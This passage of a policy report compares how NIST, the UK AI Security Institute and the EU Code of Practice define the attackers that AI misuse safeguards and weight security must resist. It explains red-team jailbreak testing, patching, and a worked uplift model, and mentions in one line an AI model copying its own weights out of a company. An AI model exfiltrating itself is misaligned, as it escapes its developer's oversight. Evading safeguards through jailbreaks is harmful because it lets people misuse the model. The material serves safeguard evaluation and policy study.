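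NIST asks developers to judge the effectiveness of safeguards such as refusals and account bans against the resources and sophistication of the adversaries they mean to stop, but it names no particular adversary. It is more specific about theft, telling developers to consider whether their security could keep out the cyber attackers they have identified, potentially including nation states.

### The status of the US draft

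NIST AI 800-1 was still a draft when these appendices appeared. NIST released it on 15 January 2025, after more than 70 experts had given feedback on the first version, and took comments until 15 March. The draft's stated basis includes Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025.

The US AI Safety Institute, which wrote the guidance, has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is unclear whether the renamed institute finalised the draft, replaced it or left it as a draft. NIST's announcement predates the new name and gives no date for a final version. Developers can still use the method, but a draft is weak evidence that the US government has settled on it.

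### The UK's five steps

The AI Security Institute's procedure is shorter than the American guidance and deals only with safeguards. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template of questions for developers to answer. The steps are as follows:

1. State the safeguard requirements. The developer turns a general policy, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, into a requirement that its safeguards must meet. This is where it can name the threat actors and any assumptions it is making.
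2. Establish a safeguards plan. The developer lists its safeguards. Some stop a person who has access from getting harmful help, some keep dangerous people from gaining access, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. Document evidence of sufficiency. The developer gathers evidence that the safeguards work, for example from red teams, existing sets of harmful requests or automated attacks. It should have outsiders collect or assess some of this evidence.
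4. Establish a plan for regular assessment. New jailbreaks can defeat a safeguard that worked at release, so the developer plans to test again.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The developer writes a justification that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so. The Institute sees value in showing this to relevant outsiders and publishing a version, with sensitive parts removed if necessary.

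The first step includes a description of the attacker, and the later steps depend on it. For example, the Institute turns a usage policy into the requirement that safeguards must prevent users from being able to carry out malicious cyberattacks with the model. Taken literally, the requirement fails if a single user succeeds, and probably no developer could meet it. In practice, developers are likely to read it more loosely, as a requirement to stop most users or those who don't try very hard.

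The Institute makes describing the attacker optional, which is odd because the description makes the requirement testable. If the requirement specified a person with no hacking experience who spends up to a month trying, the developer would know roughly whom to hire for the third step and what result would count as failure in the fifth.

### From red-team hours to a measure of effort

Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at the Institute, illustrate how a developer could follow the five steps rigorously. In their safety case, the assistant could meaningfully help someone cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards, so the developer has to show that the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

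Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need to ask at each stage. The people who build the safeguards don't see these requests, so they can't tune the safeguards to pass the test. Red-team members then try to get useful answers. They may reword a request, split it up or start with the easiest ones. For each tester, the developer plots time spent evading safeguards against the number of requests fulfilled. The developer then combines these curves and extends them to cover longer efforts than anyone has tested.

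Account bans would disrupt this test, because testers would spend much of their time opening new accounts. The developer therefore leaves their accounts open, tells the testers when it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty. To set the penalty, it has a separate team measure how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open another account. Some ways of doing this are illegal, so experts have to estimate how much time those would save.

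The test also has to account fairly for patching, the developer's updates to the safeguards to block newly discovered jailbreaks. In the safety case, the developer patches the live system every 24 hours. A tester who found a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests in one afternoon, before any patch. A real novice could use only about three answers a day, because other work would take up the rest of the time. During the test, the developer therefore patches after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes sooner.

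Clymer and colleagues also give a lot of attention to the testers' motivation. The developer hires contractors for their skill at evading safeguards, pays them a wage and a bonus for success, and drops those who do much worse than the others. None should own shares in the company, since shareholders might prefer the model to pass. A public bounty programme brings in more people, who earn money only when they succeed.

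Many of these choices make the testers harder to stop than a real novice would be. Testers can attempt requests in any order, while a real attacker needs the answers in the order of the work. Testers can also submit an answer for grading every five minutes without penalty, while a real attacker who relied on a wrong answer might lose weeks.

All of this provides a margin of safety over a novice, but it may provide none over a skilled attacker. The safety case deals with skilled attackers through one of its main claims, that the assistant can raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one particular pathway. The evidence for this claim is expert assessment of the model's capabilities. If the experts are wrong and the assistant would also help a trained chemist, the red team's results don't cover that risk.

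### The uplift model with numbers

Knowing that evasion takes a certain number of days doesn't tell a developer whether attackers will put up with it. Clymer and colleagues address this with their uplift model, in which uplift is the difference between two amounts of expected harm per year:

U = R_post − R_none

R_post is the expected harm when the assistant is available with safeguards, and R_none is the expected harm when there is no assistant. The developer calculates both with the earlier formula for R, changing only the chance of success. The table lists the inputs. All the example values are invented except the three requests a day, which Clymer and colleagues use.

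| Input | Meaning | Source | Example value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts per year | Expert judgement | 10 |
| D | Damage from a successful attempt | Expert judgement | 1,000 deaths |
| f(t) | How long attackers keep trying | Expert judgement | 60% stop on day 30, 30% on day 90, 10% on day 180 |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success with no assistant | Expert judgement | 0%, 1% and 2% on those days |
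| p_pre(t) | Chance of success with an unprotected assistant | Expert judgement informed by capability tests | 2%, 10% and 20% on those days |
| Q | Requests per day with an unprotected assistant | Expert judgement informed by capability tests | 3 |
| E(r) | Time needed to evade safeguards for r requests | Red-team test | 2 days for every 3 requests |

Three requests take one day with the unprotected assistant and three days with safeguards, because evading the safeguards adds two days. Every stage of the attack therefore takes three times as long.

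An attacker who works for 90 days gets only as far as someone with the unprotected assistant would in 30, so has a 2% chance of success. If 60 days' worth of progress gives a 6% chance, the attacker reaches that chance after 180 days. Those who give up on day 30 have made only ten days' worth of progress, so their chance is zero, because the safety case assumes that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks.

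The expected number of deaths per year in each situation is then:

No assistant: 10 × 1,000 × (0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.02) = 50

Unprotected assistant: 10 × 1,000 × (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20) = 620

Assistant with safeguards: 10 × 1,000 × (0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.06) = 120

The assistant with safeguards adds 120 − 50 = 70 expected deaths a year, compared with 570 for the one without. The developer sets the threshold for acceptable risk in advance, by putting a number on a risk level such as "high" or "medium" in its own policy. If the threshold is 100, the developer may release the model.

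If attackers are more patient than the experts thought, and 30% stop on day 30, 30% on day 90 and 40% on day 180, expected deaths rise to 110 with no assistant and 300 with the protected one. The uplift is then 190, almost twice the threshold, so the developer cannot release the model, even though the safeguards and the red team's results are unchanged.

The model would also fail if the number of attempts doubled from 10 to 20, which would give an uplift of 140. Experts would have trouble ruling out such an increase. Chemical and biological attacks are rare, and NIST notes that limited historical data makes their baseline risk hard to estimate.

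Of the seven inputs, only E(r) comes directly from testing the safeguards, and it also requires extending the curve and estimating the effect of illegal methods. The developer can make each judgement pessimistic. Clymer and colleagues recommend this in general but warn that too much pessimism leads to false alarms and burdens companies unnecessarily. They also acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false, though they think a developer can make each one conservative.

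One of the model's assumptions is that safeguards matter only because they slow attackers down. A real attacker might also give up out of fear, for example after a warning that the developer reports suspicious users to the police, and the safeguards would then do more good than the model shows. Another assumption is that a novice makes the same requests in the same order whether or not the safeguards are there. An attacker who notices that the filter blocks one topic might take a different route, which the red team's requests might not cover.

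The method works best when an attacker needs many answers over several weeks, because the delays add up. Clymer and colleagues say that a safety case of this kind is hard to justify when a few answers are enough to cause significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats for future work. Harms with many possible routes are also difficult, since no list of requests is likely to cover every route.

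### When a jailbreak spreads after release

New jailbreaks can spread at any time, so the developer in the safety case keeps testing after release and recalculates the risk as new jailbreaks appear. If the developer forecasts that the risk will exceed the threshold, it has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access to the model.

Clymer and colleagues test the one-month limit with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Novices begin their attempts at different times, so some are already halfway through when the jailbreak appears and then progress as fast as they would without safeguards. With the example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that reacts within one month would be in time.

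The three months depend on the same judgements about the attacker as before. The developer has time to react if novices need months to finish an attack, but not if an attacker could do serious harm within days of getting the jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues accept this and describe the one-month period as arbitrary. The simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't change the number or timing of attempts. That seems optimistic, because news of an easy way past the safeguards could well encourage more people to try.

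### A minimum tester but no minimum attacker

Both governments expect the tester to be at least as capable as the attacker. NIST tells developers to compensate for any gap between the red team and the threat actor, and Clymer and colleagues give their red team at least the resources a novice would have. A developer therefore can't properly support a claim to resist a PhD biologist who has six months with a short test by less expert staff.

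However, neither government sets a minimum for the attacker that safeguards must resist. NIST's three chemical and biological profiles are illustrations. The novice with less than $30,000 comes from an example safety case in the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. The Institute expects other developers to adapt the example, since some may need stricter thresholds and others may have to consider different threats. It also presents the safety case as one possible path among several.

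The US and UK governments both recommend matching the tester to the attacker, but how much the test reveals depends on which attacker the developer chooses. A developer might consider only an untrained person with $500 and a free weekend. Even if it hires a red team that is better than this person in every respect, gives the team a week, and finds that the safeguards hold, it will have learned very little about what a determined group could do.

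The guidance gives reviewers some grounds for objecting. Under the US draft, a developer should be able to explain why its list of threat profiles is adequate, and a list containing only a single unskilled amateur would be hard to defend for a model that is good at virology. Under the UK principles, outsiders may be able to read and criticise the justification. But neither text defines a minimum attacker that the developer must consider, so reviewers would have to argue from their own view of the threat.

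## The EU Code of Practice: a weight thief in numbers, a misuser left open

Unlike the American and British guidance, the EU's Code of Practice is backed by a statute, the AI Act. Two of the duties in Article 55 of the Act, testing the model and keeping it secure, concern attackers.

Providers must test their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", according to *Article 55*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the provision. They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which people or programs attack the model, to identify and mitigate systemic risks. A test by amateurs using old jailbreaks probably wouldn't meet the "state of the art" requirement. But that requirement applies to protocols and tools, and the Act doesn't describe the attacker, so a provider could use excellent tools to imitate a weak attacker.

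For security, the Act requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection", a phrase that also appears in the European Commission's *Recital 114*. The phrase does not specify the attacker either. The recital adds that models should be tested, especially before they first go on the market, by internal or independent external testers "as appropriate". Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties themselves.

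### What a company takes on by signing

The Code turns these general duties into a procedure. CSET calls the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. But the European Commission reports in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that it and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that use other methods.

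In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta was not on the list, though the Commission warns that new signatures can take time to appear.

Many of the 21 probably have no duties under the safety chapter, which matters only to providers of the most advanced models. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They also warn that the Act's computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

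A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" under *Article 55*, which the Commission then assesses. The Commission could use the Code's description of an attacker in that assessment, but a company that never signed the Code could argue for a different description. Such arguments have had practical consequences since the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, which the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) dates to 2 August 2026.

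### Ten professionals and a million euros

Signatories of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* must define a Security Goal, which specifies the threat actors that their security measures are meant to stop. Measure 6.1 lists "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The word "including" introduces this list, and the glossary defines it to mean that the listed items are a minimum. A signatory therefore can't leave outside criminals or its own staff out of its Security Goal.

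The glossary also describes the outside criminals in some detail:

- Skill and size: roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals.
- Time: several months on this one operation.
- Money: a total budget of up to EUR 1 million.
- Infrastructure: major cyberattack infrastructure that they already have.
- Access: none to the target organisation at the start.

If the ten people work for six months, EUR 1 million comes to about EUR 16,700 per person per month. That would pay good salaries but leave little for expensive purchases, such as a newly discovered flaw in widely used software. The group would have to rely mainly on its skill and the servers and tools it already controls.

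This is a fairly complete adversary specification, with two large gaps. The Code doesn't state what the thieves know about the company's systems, and it sets no success criterion, such as a maximum chance that the theft succeeds. Signatories need only keep the remaining risk "acceptable", under criteria they write themselves.

The definition also leaves out stronger non-state outsiders. A gang of fifty people with EUR 10 million, for example, is far stronger than the group in the glossary. To plan for such a gang, a signatory would have to add it under "other expected threat actors". It would have to do the same for intelligence services, which Measure 6.1 does not mention. The Security Goal must take account of the current and expected capabilities of the company's models, so a leading developer would have trouble arguing that no state was interested in its weights. But whether it had to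 plan for states would still depend on what it should expect, whereas it must plan for the ten professionals in any case.

The Code defines insiders but gives no figures for the skill, time or money that signatories should assume they have. The definition covers senior managers, researchers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who have joined the company, as well as accidental leaks. It also covers AI models, including a model that copies its own weights out of the company's systems. An engineer who downloads a file on impulse falls under the same definition as a spy who has prepared for two years.

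### The RAND scale behind the definition

The form of the definition almost certainly comes from a scale for cyber operations. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, sorts attackers into five operational capacity categories by their resources and capabilities. The top category covers the highest-priority operations of the most capable state institutions. In this category, about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation, using state infrastructure.

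Both descriptions give the number of people, their expertise, the length of time, the total budget for the specific operation and the existing infrastructure. When signatories explain how their security meets the Security Goal, they are to state how far it follows relevant standards or guidance, and Measure 7.3 of the Code names the RAND report as an example.

RAND's top group has a hundred times as many people as the Code's thieves and about a thousand times the budget. The Code's group falls around the middle of RAND's scale, above lone hackers and well below a major state. RAND describes its categories as thresholds on a continuum, so an attacker with slightly more money than the Code's group would not be a different kind of opponent.

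The scale is useful to a security team because RAND linked each category to methods of attack. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior information security staff at frontier AI companies. They then estimated how feasible each method of stealing weights would be for each category and refined the estimates in workshops. A company that must stop a mid-level group can look up which methods such a group could probably use. The scores are a rough guide, because they are rounded averages of expert opinion and most experts commented on only a minority of the methods.

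RAND did not tell companies which category of attacker they must resist. RAND's later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, applies five levels of attacker to the theft of research ideas. It describes its framework as conditional rather than prescriptive, meaning that readers choose an attacker and then look up the security that is probably necessary. The EU Code of Practice goes further by making one attacker the minimum that every signatory must resist if its model falls under the security commitment.

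They did so in a text that otherwise relies heavily on reporting. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained 16 commitments for the most capable models, and the final safety chapter has ten. In the third draft, the chairs also left out key performance indicators, told readers not to expect any in the final version, and strengthened the reporting commitments instead. The million-euro thief is therefore something of an exception, because a regulator can compare a company's plans with a description the company did not write.

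RAND's scope may explain why the exception covers only theft. Nevo and colleagues covered the theft, copying or imitation of model weights and left out misuse through a company's normal interface, though they acknowledged that it matters too. The drafters thus had a well-known scale for thieves, while the equivalent work on misusers was much less developed. Misuse is also harder to put on a single scale, because thieves all want the same file, while an attacker who seeks help with a virus needs different skills from one who wants to shut down a power grid.

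### What the thief's description is used for

Appendix 4 of the Code of Practice lists security measures that a signatory must also take to reach its Security Goal, such as keeping a register of every device that stores the weights, using strong encryption, and checking at least every six months who has access. A signatory may depart from a listed measure if it achieves the same objective another way and explains how. It may also phase in its security as the model becomes more capable, so a model early in development need not have full protection.

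The company then has to check that its security works, for example with frequent red-teaming and independent reviews. The drafters describe the attacker precisely but don't require the red team to match the ten professionals in skill, time or budget. For misuse, they describe the tester precisely but say little about the attacker.

A model is exempt from the security commitment if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption is sensible, since a thief who wants a powerful model is unlikely to spend EUR 1 million stealing one that is weaker than a model they could download. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, includes the exemption in its example framework based on the Code.

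The exemption expands whenever someone releases a better open-weight model. A company could have a duty to protect its weights in January and lose it in June without changing anything. The text also leaves open how to compare two models with different strengths. A closed model might be worse than an open one at mathematics and programming but better at virology. Since the Code is about systemic risk, the comparison should probably depend on virology, but the exemption refers only to "capabilities".

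The exemption does not cover misuse safeguards. A closed model that is weaker than an open one still needs them, even though a determined attacker could download the stronger model instead.

### How the misuser gets a description

The main rule on misuse is in Measure 5.1, which requires signatories to implement safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking. Signatories must also take into account how they release the model, which determines much of the attacker's access. The measure does not otherwise describe the attacker against whom safeguards must be "sufficiently" robust.

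A reader has to follow the Code from one measure to another to find a description. A hypothetical company, whose figures are all invented, has a new model that is good at virology.

1. Identify the risk. Appendix 1.4 lists four systemic risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The company has no choice about including biological attacks.
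2. Write the scenarios. Under Measure 2.2, the company develops "appropriate" scenarios in which the risk could materialise, and their number and detail must also be appropriate. It writes one about a person with no laboratory training who has an ordinary account and spends two weeks trying to get help.
3. Model and estimate the risk. Measure 3.3 tells the company to build on its scenarios when it works out how the harm could happen. It then estimates probability and severity, and a rating such as "moderate" is enough.
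4. Find out what the model can do. Appendix 3.2 requires evaluators to use elicitation, which is technical work to draw out the most a model can do. They must at least match the elicitation capabilities of the "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario", which here means the untrained person from step 2.
5. Test the safeguards. Under Appendix 3.3, the tests must be as broad and deep as the company's reliance on the safeguards demands, and must include adversarial pressure. The company hires experts, who need 150 hours to develop a universal jailbreak.
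6. Decide and report. The company judges whether the risk is acceptable under its own criteria and explains its reasoning in a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models.

The person in the scenario has two weeks, or about 80 working hours, and less skill than the experts. The company concludes that this person would almost certainly fail and that the safeguards are sufficiently robust.

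In step 2, the company could instead write a scenario in which a trained microbiologist and a friend who is good at jailbreaking have six months. At 40 hours a week, the friend alone would have about 1,040 hours, nearly seven times what the experts needed. The company could then hardly call its safeguards sufficient, even though the model, the safeguards and the experts' result would be unchanged.

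The table sets out how much of each attacker the Code describes.

| Part of the specification | Weight thief from outside | Misuser |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Stealing or getting unauthorised access to the weights | One of the listed harms, such as a biological attack |
| Access | None to the company at the start | Depends on how the provider releases the model |
| Knowledge | Open | Open |
| Skill | Ten experienced cybersecurity professionals | The provider's scenario |
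| Resources | Several months, up to EUR 1 million, major infrastructure | The provider's scenario |
| Number | Ten people in one operation; number of operations open | The provider's scenario |
| Success criterion | Acceptable risk | "Sufficiently robust" safeguards and acceptable risk |

One other passage, in Appendix 1.3, comes close to describing the misuser. It lists the potential number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors among the possible sources of systemic risk. These are the right things to ask about, and they overlap substantially with NIST's questions about attackers. But the appendix gives no values for them and sets no minimum level of attacker that a provider must assume.

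### Elicitation is not the same as evasion

The duty to match the misuse actor is in the part of the Code on elicitation, but drawing out a model's abilities is a different task from getting past its safeguards. Evaluators often measure abilities on a version with few or no safeguards, and Appendix 3.4 of the Code directs signatories to provide such a version where appropriate. An evaluator can match a misuse actor's elicitation on that version without attempting a jailbreak.

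Appendix 3.3, which covers safeguards, doesn't mention misuse actors. It requires "at least state-of-the-art techniques" and has signatories consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has circumvented them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change.

The Code probably requires safeguard testers to match the attacker in the provider's scenario, although a company could argue that they need not match anyone in particular. Appendix 3.2 applies to model evaluations in general, which include the safeguard tests in Appendix 3.3. Prompt engineering, one of the listed elicitation techniques, also overlaps heavily with jailbreaking. But even on this reading, if the scenario describes a weak attacker, testers only have to match that attacker.

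The state-of-the-art requirement makes up for much of this in the test itself. In the example, the company had to use strong methods even though its scenario featured an amateur, so it could not simply have given two amateurs a list of old jailbreaks. The strong methods found a jailbreak that an amateur would have missed. But the requirement doesn't cover how to judge the result. The company still has to decide whether 150 hours of expert work for a universal jailbreak is long enough, and it bases that decision on its own scenario.

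### How free the choice is

The Code lets a signatory choose which misuser its safeguards must resist, but it sets several limits on that choice, some of them quite strong.

The list of specified risks limits which attackers a signatory can ignore, since a signatory can't exclude a dangerous biologist by deciding that biology is outside its concerns. The description of the risk also gives some indication of who the attackers are. It covers models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors, which suggests people who could not have managed alone. It also covers models that significantly increase the potential impact of an attack, which suggests people who already have some ability. A company that considered only novices would address the first part of the description but would have to explain why the second did not apply to its model.

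Signatories' evaluation teams must also combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk concerned, which a relevant PhD or three years of directly relevant work would indicate. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most evaluations. Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the signatory has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. These requirements describe the testers and the testing period, and the 20-day example does not set how long safeguards must withstand an attack.

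The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for the possibility that evaluators failed to draw out the model's full abilities and that someone circumvents the safeguards. The margin need only be "appropriate". In the example, the jailbreak took 150 hours, so the safeguards pass if the margin adds 50% to the novice's 80 hours, making 120, but fail if it doubles them to 160. Both margins sound reasonable, but neither raises the threshold close to the 1,040 hours of the second scenario. A margin can correct for errors in an estimate about one attacker, but it can't make up for leaving a much stronger attacker out of the assessment.

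The state-of-the-art duty covers how signatories model risk as well as how they test. If the leading method is to specify the attacker's skill, time and budget, as Clymer and colleagues do, a vague scenario about "malicious users" may no longer be enough. METR reads the Code as requiring developers to meet and exceed best practice. The glossary supports this reading, since it defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice.

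Best practice, though, means what the providers of these models accept as best. If every leading company plans only for novices, a company that wants to do better has no obvious way to know how much stronger an attacker to plan for. The most detailed published example also features a novice, so a company that copied it exactly would satisfy the demand for an explicit attacker without covering skilled ones.

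The most important limit may be the Model Report. In it, the company must justify in detail why it accepts the risk, state the conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe the results of its risk modelling. It must explain how its safeguards meet Measure 5.1 and where they fall short. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, and report what access and resources it gave its testers. The report must include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more.

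A company would have trouble hiding from the AI Office that it tested its safeguards against a very weak attacker. If it claims in its report that the safeguards are robust, but the samples and budgets show a brief test against simple questions, an attentive official should notice. The AI Office receives the report without redactions unless national security law requires them. The public gets a summary at most, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The company may remove sensitive commercial information from this summary, along with anything that would weaken its safeguards.

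However, Measure 7.3 explicitly requires the report to describe the Security Goal, and therefore the thieves, but has no matching requirement for the misuser. A good account of the risk modelling would normally show which misusers the company had in mind, though an official might have to piece this together from several parts of the report.

Finally, signatories agree to interpret every measure in light of the Code's purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. An absurd scenario would conflict with that purpose even if it satisfied the wording of each measure. If the company with the virology model had considered only a teenager working for one afternoon, the AI Office would have strong grounds to object.

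These limits mean that the company's choice of attacker is not entirely free. They fix the kinds of harm, raise the quality of the tests and require the company to defend its reasoning. They rule out an attacker as weak as a teenager with a free afternoon, but they do not specify whether to assume an untrained person with two weeks or a microbiologist with a skilled friend and six months. In the example, that choice made the difference between passing and failing. A company could defend choosing the untrained person by pointing to its estimate of who is likely to attack, and an official who preferred the microbiologist would have no figure in the Code to cite.

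A narrow scenario can also reduce a provider's obligations for its next model. If the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, the provider can skip some obligations, including independent external evaluation for that risk. One condition is that the provider foresees no materially different risk scenario for the new model. If the first set of scenarios covered only novices, the provider could overlook a new danger from skilled attackers because it had never written a scenario about them. Two other conditions make this less likely. The new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has grown.

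### Outsiders with their own attacker

The Code lets independent external evaluators test the model against an attacker whom the provider did not choose. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of these evaluators free access, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer. The evaluators get the most capable version on the market and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards.

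The provider sets and publishes the criteria for selecting these evaluators. It may not retaliate against them for their tests or for publishing the results if they follow certain rules. It must generally allow publication within 30 business days, but it can ask for longer in exceptional cases, such as when the findings would materially increase the risk.

An outside team could therefore spend three months imitating the microbiologist and the friend instead of the company's two-week novice. If the team succeeded, the company might have to revise its Model Report, because it must update the report when new information materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. The company could still argue that the team had imitated an unlikely attacker, but it would have to make that argument to the AI Office, which would also have the team's findings.

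### Where a more definite misuser could come from

In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code recommend reviewing it regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. On a two-year schedule, the first review would fall around July 2027. They also want the AI Office to issue continuing guidance on how to comply as the technology develops.

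In September 2026 the European Commission still presented the Code as the text published on 10 July 2025. It also said that signatories had set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. A group like this could agree on which misusers safeguards must resist without changing the text, though its members would include the companies responsible for those safeguards.

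The AI Office could also act through the Code as it stands. Signatories must interpret the safety chapter together with any AI Office guidance on the Act. When they identify risks, they must consider relevant information from the AI Office, its Scientific Panel of Independent Experts, and other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. Measure 3.3 requires them to account for that information in their risk modelling.

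If the AI Office published a profile of a biological attacker with stated training, budget and time, signatories would at least have to consider it. They could still reject it, because taking information into account does not require adopting it. But a company that preferred its own profile of a novice with two weeks would have to explain in its Model Report why it had set aside the regulator's, and the AI Office could cite a specific attacker in its reply.

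## Attackers in technical cybersecurity standards for AI

Technical standards for AI security mostly list types of attack rather than define a single attacker, and they leave each organisation to work out which attacks threaten it, a process called threat modelling. The attacker in these standards is usually an outsider who wants to harm the organisation or its customers, so the standards are less useful against people who misuse a model.

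### The British code and the European standard built on it

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* has 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models. It is voluntary, so "shall" marks a requirement only for organisations that choose to follow it. Under provision 2.2, developers and system operators (the organisations that deploy AI) shall build systems that can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". Under provision 3.1, they "shall analyse threats and manage security risks to their systems".

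Provision 2.2 probably covers jailbreaks, because the glossary's definition of adversarial attacks includes specially crafted inputs meant to cause errors or unintended outcomes. That definition covers both a jailbreak copied from a forum and one that a specialist spent a month building. The provision doesn't specify whether a chatbot must withstand both, so it is unclear whether blocking only the copied one is enough.

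Provision 3.1 adds that threat modelling should address AI-specific attacks. Its examples are data poisoning (tampering with training data), model inversion and membership inference. In the last two, an attacker uses the model's outputs to learn about its training data. The examples don't include jailbreaking. Under Provision 3.1.3, system operators choose their controls partly by cost, "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". Operators therefore decide which attackers to consider and how much to spend on stopping them.

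The British text has since become a European standard. The UK government had promised to submit its Code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) in April as a technical specification, TS 104 223. In December ETSI reissued it under the same title as a full European standard, EN 304 223, which keeps both duties in the same words and still refers to "the voluntary Code" in its definition of end-users. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. DSIT (2025), the British ministry responsible, promised in a press release to update the Code to mirror whatever ETSI produced.

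EN 304 223 is a European standard, but it isn't tied to any EU statute. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no associated directives or regulations. Following EN 304 223 therefore doesn't bring the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. It could still spread through contracts, because an organisation that follows it should also ensure that its outside providers do.

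The standard is a little more definite about testers. Under EN 304 223, organisations should use independent security testers with technical skills relevant to their systems. A separate ETSI report on security testing has a section on techniques "requiring full knowledge" of the system. Using those techniques would imitate a very well-informed attacker, but neither the British Code nor EN 304 223 requires them.

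### One duty, followed to a worked example

The UK government commissioned a guide to show organisations how to carry out the Code. Sotiropoulos, in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, applies each provision to four imaginary cases. One is a technology company that builds a large language model and sells access to it, which is the closest match to a frontier developer. For this company, the threat-modelling duty in provision 3.1 works out roughly as follows:

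1. The company documents each threat, with its likelihood and the severity of its potential impacts on the model and the wider system. It lists mitigations from the public catalogues kept by OWASP and MITRE, two organisations that collect known attacks and defences.
2. It starts from the threats in another of the four cases, a fraud detection system. These include poisoning, tampering with the model, and inputs that slip past it.
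3. It then concentrates on the risks of generative AI, such as "overreliance, jailbreaking the LLM, and their safety, ethical, social, and regulatory consequences".
4. Reviewers from several disciplines examine the threat model before the company approves the system.
5. The company gives a high priority to the known risks of general-purpose models. The example in the guide is copyright violation, which could make the company liable.

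Jailbreaking appears in step 3. The company's entry might read: "Threat: jailbreaking. Likelihood: medium. Severity: high. Mitigation: filters on inputs and outputs." The entry would look the same whether the company had in mind a bored student or a skilled group with six months to spend. The likelihood depends heavily on who is attempting the jailbreak, but the guide's instructions for this duty don't call for the company to record that.

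A careful company might describe the attacker anyway. Sotiropoulos's guide suggests two established threat-modelling methods, STRIDE and PASTA, and treats them as interchangeable. PASTA would probably lead analysts to describe an attacker, because it has them simulate attacks from the attacker's side. But STRIDE sorts threats by type, such as tampering or impersonation, so an analyst can complete it without imagining any particular person.

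### Article 15 and the standard meant to support it

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It also lists attacks that providers must address where appropriate, including data poisoning and inputs designed to make the model err. A separate provision, Article 55, covers the most capable general-purpose models.

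The law defines the attacker only by their relationship to the system, as an unauthorised third party, who could be a teenager or an intelligence service. Providers must take measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, so they decide for themselves how capable an attacker to defend against.

CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards organisations, are drafting a standard, prEN 18282, to add the detail. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a security measure adequately achieves its goal. Criteria for a filter would have to depend on who is attacking it.

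The draft's part on adversarial testing has a clause headed "Attacker knowledge assumptions", which resembles the NIST taxonomy's grading of attackers by what they know. The clause is less than a page long, and no other clause heading mentions the attacker's skill, time or money. The drafters could have gone further, since outside AI, the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying IT products, already rates attacks by the time, expertise, equipment and inside knowledge they need.

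The draft also gives generative AI little space. It divides its measures against data poisoning and four other problems into ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each one, but it covers threats to generative models in about a page, with no such breakdown. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use a different one, provided it can justify the choice in its technical documentation.

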